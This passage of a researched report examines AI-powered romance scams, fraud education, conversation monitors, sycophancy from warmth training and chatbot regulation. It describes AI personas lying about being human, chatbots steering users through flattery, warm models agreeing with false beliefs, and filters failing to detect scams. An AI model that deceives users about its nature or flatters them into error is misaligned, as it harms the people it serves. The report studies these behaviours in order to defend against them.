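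The comparison also wasn't exact, because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, with different pretexts. Some people may just have preferred one app. The human partners didn't have a scammer's months of practice and weren't under the threats that drive forced workers. Another ten people had enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, so 46% isn't an estimate of how many people would lose money.

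The result on trust is more convincing, because every participant rated both partners. The AI's attentiveness probably explains much of the difference. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, which replied within minutes and restarted lapsed conversations, and one participant called it "a very good listener".

Suspicion didn't protect people much. Some participants briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because its replies showed so much knowledge, but nearly all of them convinced themselves that it was. One grew suspicious because the replies were so caring, and asked whether the friend was using AI to write them. The AI answered that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

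Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had earlier explained away. The question was also easier than the one participants had faced during the week, because they now knew there was an AI and had only two candidates to choose from. Similarly, people who could spot manipulation in a quiz after watching prebunking videos didn't use the skill while scrolling through a mixed feed.

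Asking the friend whether they are an AI doesn't solve the problem. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same human persona and asked them in several ways whether they were AI, and none ever answered that it was.

Automated filters did no better than the participants. Gressel and colleagues ran three content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations covering the hook and line stages. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, Meta's 2.0% and Google's 1.6%, but every flag was a false alarm. One filter classed a joke about finding someone's awkwardness endearing as harassment. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of conversations about tax scams, which contain threats and demands. The filters checked one message at a time, and the individual messages in a budding friendship contain nothing wrong, which is also a problem for a person who has learned to look for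 suspicious messages.

### Fraud education and real losses

Workplace phishing trials count clicks on simulated emails, but a few trials of consumer education have measured whether people lose money. The consumer trials had better results than we would expect from the phishing trials.

The largest is a trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda, which *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes. The training was an audio game played on a basic phone. Players followed a couple who ran a small business and chose how the couple should respond to a call asking for a PIN, a call from someone posing as their mobile money provider, and news of a prize that was too good to be true. After each choice, players heard what happened next. The game taught a single routine: stop, check through a trusted channel, then act by refusing, leaving or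 reporting.

Bird and Mazer report that six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance reports in *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* that the share of people who said they had lost money in the previous six months fell from 7.1% to 5.7%. This is also a 20% drop, so the saving seems to come from fewer people losing money rather than from smaller losses. That is one fewer victim for about every 70 people trained, which is a modest but worthwhile benefit for an 18-minute game that costs almost nothing to deliver.

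The losses are self-reported, but the researchers also found a rise in actual complaints to Uganda's regulator. Trained users saved and borrowed more through mobile money and felt safer using it, so they hadn't simply become afraid of it. Text-message reminders had no significant effect on people who hadn't played the game.

The best evidence on observed behaviour comes from American victims of postal scams, such as fake lotteries that charge a fee to release the winnings. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes an experiment with the US Postal Inspection Service, which intercepts payments on their way to scammers. The researchers took victims' addresses from the intercepted envelopes, randomly assigned some households to receive warnings, and watched for new payments from the same addresses.

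Some households got a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and how to spot other scams. Others got the letter and five further mailings, two weeks apart, which encouraged them to see themselves as "fraud fighters". *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over four months, the letter alone reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6% and the full campaign by 22.4%. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) gives the full campaign's effect as five percentage points (p = 0.029) among 2,253 participants. Together, these figures imply that repeat victimisation fell from about 22% to 17% with the full campaign. The letter's effect would then be about two points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The mailings continued for about half of the four months,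 so the trial doesn't show how long the benefit would last without them.

A general warning seems to do much less than the Ugandan game, which made people practise, or the American letter, which told people that they themselves had just paid a scammer. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024) studied a warning that a large Danish bank sent to its clients over 40, and found no significant effect on fraud. This wasn't a randomised trial, but the result agrees with the failure of the Ugandan text messages.

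Other studies measure only judgement or intentions. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a scam-inoculation game with 3,000 people in India. Players spent about 15 minutes on simulated scams that used techniques such as fake testimonials, appeals to emotion and small requests that grow into larger ones. They then judged five scams and five genuine offers. The game improved their ability to identify scams more than awareness videos and safety tips did, and the improvement was still there 21 days later. Players at first became too suspicious of genuine offers, but this wore off.

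That pattern looks like real learning, since general suspicion would have faded for scams and genuine offers alike. However, the researchers planned to recontact only the game and video groups after 21 days, so they had no untrained group to compare them with at that point. *Multimodal anti fraud education improves cognitive emotional and behavioral engagement* (2025) found that videos improved understanding and intentions more than text did among 220 people aged 60 and over. Good intentions are weak evidence of protection, since some employees know the phishing rules and click anyway.

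Romance-baiting ends in investment fraud, and the benefit of lessons about investment fraud fades without reminders. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (2021), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues gave a representative sample of American adults a short online lesson. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee that advises the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, reports that the benefit lasted at least three months, but only for people who got a reminder. After six months, people who had taken the lesson were no better than anyone else at telling real investment offers from fraudulent ones.

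None of these trials involved a friendship with the scammer. The Ugandan scams lasted one call, and Langton and DeLiema note that nobody has tested their approach against scams on websites, social media or the phone. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) is closer in format because students practise in simulated scam conversations with a language model, but a student who knows the conversation is a scam has no reason to become attached to the scammer.

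### Detecting a false friend or keeping a rule

Fraud courses teach people both to detect whether someone is lying and to follow fixed rules whoever is asking, such as never investing through someone they have met only online. In a phishing course, checking the sender's address is detection, while "do not act from inside the message" is a rule.

People are likely to get worse at detecting a scam as a friendship grows, because they count kindness as evidence of sincerity. Suppose a woman at first thinks a new online friend is equally likely to be genuine or a scammer. She treats each day of kind, attentive messages as 1.2 times as likely to come from a genuine friend as from a scammer. After 30 such days, she puts the chance of a scam at 0.4%. But a competent scammer is kind and attentive every day too, so the messages aren't evidence either way, and her estimate should still be 50%. At 0.4%,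 she would expect to lose only about $42 on average by investing $10,000 on his advice, and almost any promised profit would outweigh that.

If she keeps the rule, it doesn't matter what she believes about him. She can adopt it before they meet, when she has no feelings to protect, and like "don't click", it applies to a specific act. She also doesn't have to accuse him of anything, because she would refuse a genuine friend as well. She would lose little by doing so, since she can invest through a bank.

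The Ugandan trial offers some support for rules, since it taught a fixed routine and the benefit lasted for months. The FTC review also describes a 2003 study by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, in which people who made their own plan for ending a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later fake scam call. But the Ugandan game also taught people to spot scams, and neither study compared teaching a rule with teaching detection.

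Other studies in the review show how easily people disregard a warning when dealing with a friendly person. Junger and colleagues (2017) had a researcher in a shopping area ask people to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal information. Some questionnaires had a warning on every page never to share personal data or bank details, but people who received these were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number than people who saw no warning. The researcher was a polite stranger they had met minutes earlier, whereas a scammer may have been talking to the victim for months. In another study, people who had paid scammers with gift cards recalled seeing warning signs in the shops, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

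The results may differ because those people had only read a rule, whereas the Ugandan users practised one and AARP's participants wrote their own. But practice has limits too. After the Ugandan training, 17.6% of users still said they shared their phone, SIM or PIN information with others, compared with 19.7% of users without the training. Some may have shared it with relatives they had good reason to trust, but scammers also use trust to get people to make exceptions.

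A rule also depends on people noticing that it applies. After three months, a victim may think of the scammer as her partner, not as someone she met online. A rule about "anyone I haven't met in person" would be harder to reinterpret. The scammer may never ask for money directly and may only suggest that she try an app with a small amount of her own, so the rule has to cover small trials too. Telling a friend or relative about the rule in advance would also help. The FTC review cites research suggesting that talking to another person can help, perhaps because that person isn't caught up in the emotion.

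It is therefore reasonable to guess that a rule protects people who are attached to a scammer better than trying to spot the scam does, but nobody seems to have tested this. Gressel and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to do so. Before the week began, some participants would learn the signs of a false friend, some would practise refusing to install anything an online contact recommends, and some would receive no training. The experiment would need hundreds of people instead of 22.

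Even a rule that works protects only the victim's money. Someone who follows it may still confide for months in a person who doesn't exist. A flattering assistant asks for nothing, so there is no equivalent rule for dealing with one.

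## Where safeguards should sit

Most employers run technical defences against phishing that work whether or not staff notice anything wrong. If education protects people only partly against persuasive AI, other safeguards have to cover the rest, and phishing defences are a good source of ideas for them.

### Phishing defences that don't depend on suspicion

A mail filter checks a message before the employee sees it. The owner of a domain can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its email, so a filter can reject a message that forges the finance director's exact address. A message from a lookalike domain passes that check, so the filter has to rely on other evidence, such as where the links lead.

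A passkey protects the login without relying on the employee to spot a fake page. When an employee sets one up, their phone or computer creates a secret key tied to one web address. At each login the site sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key, but only if the browser is at the right address. On a fake page whose address differs by one letter, the device finds no key to use, and the employee has no password to give away even if they believe the page is real. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys, which work in much the same way.

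Payment checks are a less technical safeguard. Many finance departments don't let anyone change a supplier's bank details until a second person has called the supplier on a number already on file. Even if a clerk believed every word of a fraudulent email requesting a change, this check would stop the money from going to the fraudster.

Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 emails asking for passwords. With no filter and a 10% risk per email, staff would fall for 100 of them. A filter that stops 95% of the emails would leave 50, and staff would fall for five, so the filter prevents 95 failures. Training that lowers the risk to 8.3% would prevent about one more, leaving about four. If the company accepts only passkeys, those four would be harmless.

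### What carries over to a conversation

| Phishing defence | Scammer's AI | Chatbot told to argue a case | Assistant that flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter** | Blocking suspicious accounts | A monitor that warns the user | A model that flatters less |
| **Passkey** | Nothing similar | Nothing similar | Nothing similar |
| **Payment check** | Delays and questions from the bank | Only if it is selling something | Nothing similar |

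Passkeys work against phishing because a device can check whether a web address is correct. They have no counterpart for emotionally persuasive AI because no check that simple can distinguish a real friend from a false one, or sound advice from flattery.

Filters that check messages one at a time caught none of Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting conversations. A dating or messaging platform might do better by looking at how an account behaves, such as whether it sends the same opening line to hundreds of strangers. When the persuasive messages come from an AI assistant, its developer can do more than any mail filter, because the developer can change what the model writes.

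Of the defenses against phishing, payment checks carry over best to emotionally persuasive AI. They apply to a specific act, the payment, and work however fond the victim is of the scammer, at least if the bank doesn't rely on the victim's assurance that the payment is legitimate.

### A warning during the conversation

A separate program that monitors the conversation is the closest thing a chat has to a mail filter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one called AI Watchdog, which appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat. A second AI model checks each exchange for five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, introducing topics the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. When it detects one, the dog barks and the program displays the suspected tactic and a question for the user about the reply.

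The experiment described earlier, in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a manipulative chatbot, tested this program. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of the tactics, and participants then made a choice. Some groups got a briefing on the tactics beforehand, a form of prebunking, while others got the dog's warnings as they went along.

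| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | p, compared with no help | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | – | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 0.073 | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 0.073 | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 | 0.7% |

(The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.)

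Only the dismissable warnings made a significant difference. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, and flagging did not differ significantly between groups. Poonsiriwong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can resist manipulation without recognising it. That may be right, but people who had just watched the dog bark at a message had little reason to flag it themselves.

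With 30 people per group, the estimates are rough. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 28 percentage points for the effect of the dismissable warnings. The prebunking result is less negative than "not significant" suggests. Both briefed groups followed the chatbot about 12 points less often than people without help, and combining them, which the researchers hadn't planned, gives an interval of roughly 4 to 20 points. The six-point gap between the briefed groups and the dismissable warnings could easily be chance. So the experiment is decent evidence that warnings during a conversation help, but not that they help more than a briefing given minutes earlier. That comparison may not hold for a course taken months earlier.

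The detector also gave frequent warnings. People in the group with dismissable warnings saw about 13 in 28 messages, and about four of those came where the researchers had scripted no manipulation. That is tolerable when a third of the messages are manipulative, but an ordinary assistant presumably manipulates less often. If one message in 20 were manipulative and the detector kept the same accuracy, it would give about 26 warnings per 100 messages, and five out of six would be false. People get used to repeated warnings, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note, and would probably stop paying attention to these within a week.

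The main measure counted only choices that followed a manipulative message, so it can't show whether warned participants became better judges or just less inclined to accept anything the chatbot suggested.

The experiment is also closer to a chatbot that argues a case than to one that comforts. Its flattery was a compliment attached to a suggestion, which people could reject. Nobody had asked for reassurance about a personal decision, such as whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a similar monitor for companion chatbots, called SHIELD, but its developers tested it only on artificial single-turn exchanges.

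A monitor has to read everything the user writes, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The researchers want monitors to run on the user's own device, although their prototype sent conversations to a server. They also want independent audits, because a program that changes people's choices without making them feel more manipulated could push them toward whatever its owner wanted.

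### What training for warmth does to a model

A warm tone did little to change people's judgement in the experiments described earlier, but it may do more harm by changing what the model writes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five AI models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

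All five models became less accurate. The average increase in errors depended on what the user had written besides the question:

| Message | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model politely disagrees, while the warm model sympathizes with the user and agrees that the Earth is flat.

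To check whether extra training of any kind would have damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These did about as well as the originals or better. With one exception, the warm models also scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

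The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract are well above the averages. The questions also had clear right answers, unlike most questions about a quarrel, though Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs of the same pattern in personal advice. They used a simple training method. Large companies have more elaborate ones, and might reward warmth and accuracy together or train on examples of kind disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. The experiment shows that a developer who adds warmth through simple training, as many makers of companion apps probably do, is likely to get some sycophancy with it, but nobody has shown that a warm model has to be inaccurate.

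What a model knows about a user can also make it more or less willing to challenge them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with invented user profiles that included details such as age, job and personality. The profiles generally made the models more validating. They also made models giving personal advice more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, where the models acted more like peers, the profiles made them more open to the user's position. If these results hold for real users, an AI companion that knows someone well would be a riskier judge of their quarrels than an AI adviser with the same information.

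### Rewriting the question

The simplest way to reduce sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but this works unevenly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which the user was one party to a dispute. The instruction made GPT-4.1 lean against the user, while a smaller model still sided with the user almost regardless.

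In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute changed the user's message instead. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into statements that made the same claim. Three AI models responded to every question and statement, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

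Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the sycophancy scale. Scores were higher still when the user expressed a belief ("I believe...") and highest when the user expressed conviction.

The researchers then had an AI turn statements into questions before answering. On their statistical scale, this reduced sycophancy by 0.97 when one model did both steps, and by 1.68 when a separate model did the rephrasing and passed on only the question. Telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy by 0.62.

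Some of that improvement is almost automatic, since a model that sees only a question has no user opinion to agree with. The method is attractive because it removes that opinion, much as a passkey removes the password a phisher could steal. A developer could build it in for everyone, including people who have never heard of sycophancy, whereas Koyuturk and colleagues had to teach their participants to write more neutral prompts.

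However, the experiment involved no users, and two of the three models tested also served as the graders. Koyuturk and colleagues' participants got less biased replies but made no better decisions, and the same could happen here. Rephrasing also can't supply information the user left out. A model could turn "I'm sure I was right to leave my sister's wedding early" into a neutral question, but its answer would still be based only on the user's account of the wedding.

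### What the law requires

Four sets of rules show the range of approaches:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Relies on disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Largely |
| New York's S9051B | Signed; in force from January 2027 | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | In force since February 2025 | No |
| UK reimbursement of scam victims | In force since October 2024 | No, but ignoring a specific warning can count against a victim |

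California's governor approved SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it is time for a break. A person harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Operators must file annual reports from July 2027, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

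The suicide procedure could save lives whether or not disclosure works. The notices are less promising, since a banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' warning-label experiment. Disclosure should matter more when people think they are talking to a person, as Gressel and colleagues' participants did, but scammers won't comply with a disclosure requirement.

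New York goes much further. Ibrahim and colleagues cite its bill as an example of proposed warning labels, but the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans features instead of labelling them. The twelve banned kinds include:

- flattery or sycophancy
- personal opinions and emotional appeals
- any suggestion that the chatbot is human, has feelings or has a relationship with the user
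- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- encouragement to keep the conversations secret
- use of health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago

The ban protects minors and any user whose age the operator hasn't checked. An adult who wants a chatbot that remembers personal troubles from earlier conversations will therefore have to prove their age. The ban covers general assistants as well as companion apps, with exceptions for tools limited to uses such as customer service. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

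This rule addresses sycophancy more directly than any other here, but the law doesn't define the word. A tutor can presumably say "well done" to a 12-year-old who solves an equation but not to one who gets it wrong, and many cases fall between these. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asked in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The ban on remembering personal matters should make it harder for attachment to form, but if Kelley and Riedl's result extends to remembered conversations, the ban could also make an assistant less likely to challenge a teenager who needs it.

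California moved in a similar direction in September 2026, when it passed a law that, Levy reports, requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. Because developers choose the method, the law doesn't have to define flattery, but its results depend on how strict the auditors are.

The EU's ban has the broadest wording. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects adults as well as children, and it applies even if the company did not intend the harm. Another clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

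But each of those conditions narrows the ban. Sycophancy that results from training on user ratings is hard to call purposeful. Being too sure that you were right about your sister probably doesn't count as significant harm, though a delusional spiral might. The ban fits a scammer's AI almost perfectly, but people running scams from criminal compounds are already breaking more serious laws.

### When the money leaves

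The British approach is to accept that some people will be deceived and to set rules for who pays. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. A firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment, unless the customer's vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves.

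This gives banks a reason to stop scams that warnings alone never gave them. A bank can see that an 80-year-old who has never bought shares is sending £20,000 to an account opened last week, and that three other customers have paid the same account. The victim sees only a friend's advice. UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate, which gives the victim time to talk to somebody else. (It also gives the scammer time to coach them on what to tell the bank.)

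The scheme often doesn't cover romance-baiting. It applies to transfers to accounts that the customer doesn't control, but victims often move money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name before sending it to the fake investment site. To the bank, the first transfer looks like a customer paying themselves. Closing this gap would mean extending the duty to cryptocurrency firms, or making banks responsible for what happens after a legitimate transfer, which banks would understandably resist.

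People harmed by flattery can't be reimbursed, because there is no sum to refund. A court might award damages after a suicide or a breakdown, and eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. But nobody can sue over a smaller harm, such as becoming less willing to apologise because of an assistant's flattery.

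### Who should carry the burden

Lawyers and economists who study accidents often argue that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense and effort. With phishing, an employer can introduce passkeys once, while 10,000 employees would have to stay alert every day. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can test a model on thousands of quarrels before release and correct it once for every user, while each user sees only their own conversation and is usually thinking about the quarrel.

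The usual objection is that people become careless when someone else covers their losses. This is a fair concern about reimbursement, and it is part of the reason for the gross negligence exception. It applies less to flattery, because making an assistant more honest wouldn't make people more careless about, for example, starting arguments with a sister.

Paternalism is a more serious objection. Adults are entitled to prefer a kind assistant to a blunt one, just as they may choose their friends. Noshin and colleagues report that some people who seek affirmation from ChatGPT are isolated or dealing with trauma. These people may have nobody else to ask, so the realistic alternative to a flattering assistant could be no conversation at all. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, talking to a flattering AI didn't reduce the time people spent with others, so the fear that warm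 AI will replace human company isn't well supported so far.

The objection is strong against banning warmth for adults, but none of the rules above does that. It is weaker against making models more honest, because a user who wants comfort hasn't necessarily asked for bad judgement too. Someone grieving may want only sympathy, but someone deciding whether to resign also needs to be reminded of their mortgage. A developer could make models warm and honest by default and let adults choose something softer. Warnings can also respect choice, and in the AI Watchdog experiment, the warning people could dismiss worked at least as well as the one that made them stop and write.

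Developers may not want to adopt these safeguards. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. found that users tend to prefer a flattering AI, so a company could lose customers to its rivals if it made its assistant more honest and they did not.

Public embarrassment sometimes pushes companies to make their chatbots less flattering. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained about its excessive flattery. But users complain only about flattery they notice, and milder flattery is better for business. This is the best argument for rules that apply to every company. Enforcing them would require measuring how a model behaves, since a company can comply with a disclosure rule without making its assistant any less flattering.

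Neither law nor conscience will restrain everyone who runs an AI model. Four of the five models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to be warmer were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, and the training needed only two or three high-end graphics processors. In an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they warned that bad actors could use such models to exploit vulnerable people. A criminal who runs a model on their own hardware has no developer monitoring it, can remove any safeguards that came with it, and won't add new ones.

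User education is hardest to replace in the weeks before any payment, when a pleasant stranger is asking about someone's day. A bank can step in once there is a payment to question, and a platform can step in if the account behaves oddly enough to notice, but until then often nobody else can help. A person who has already decided never to invest through anyone they haven't met in person has some protection during those early weeks.
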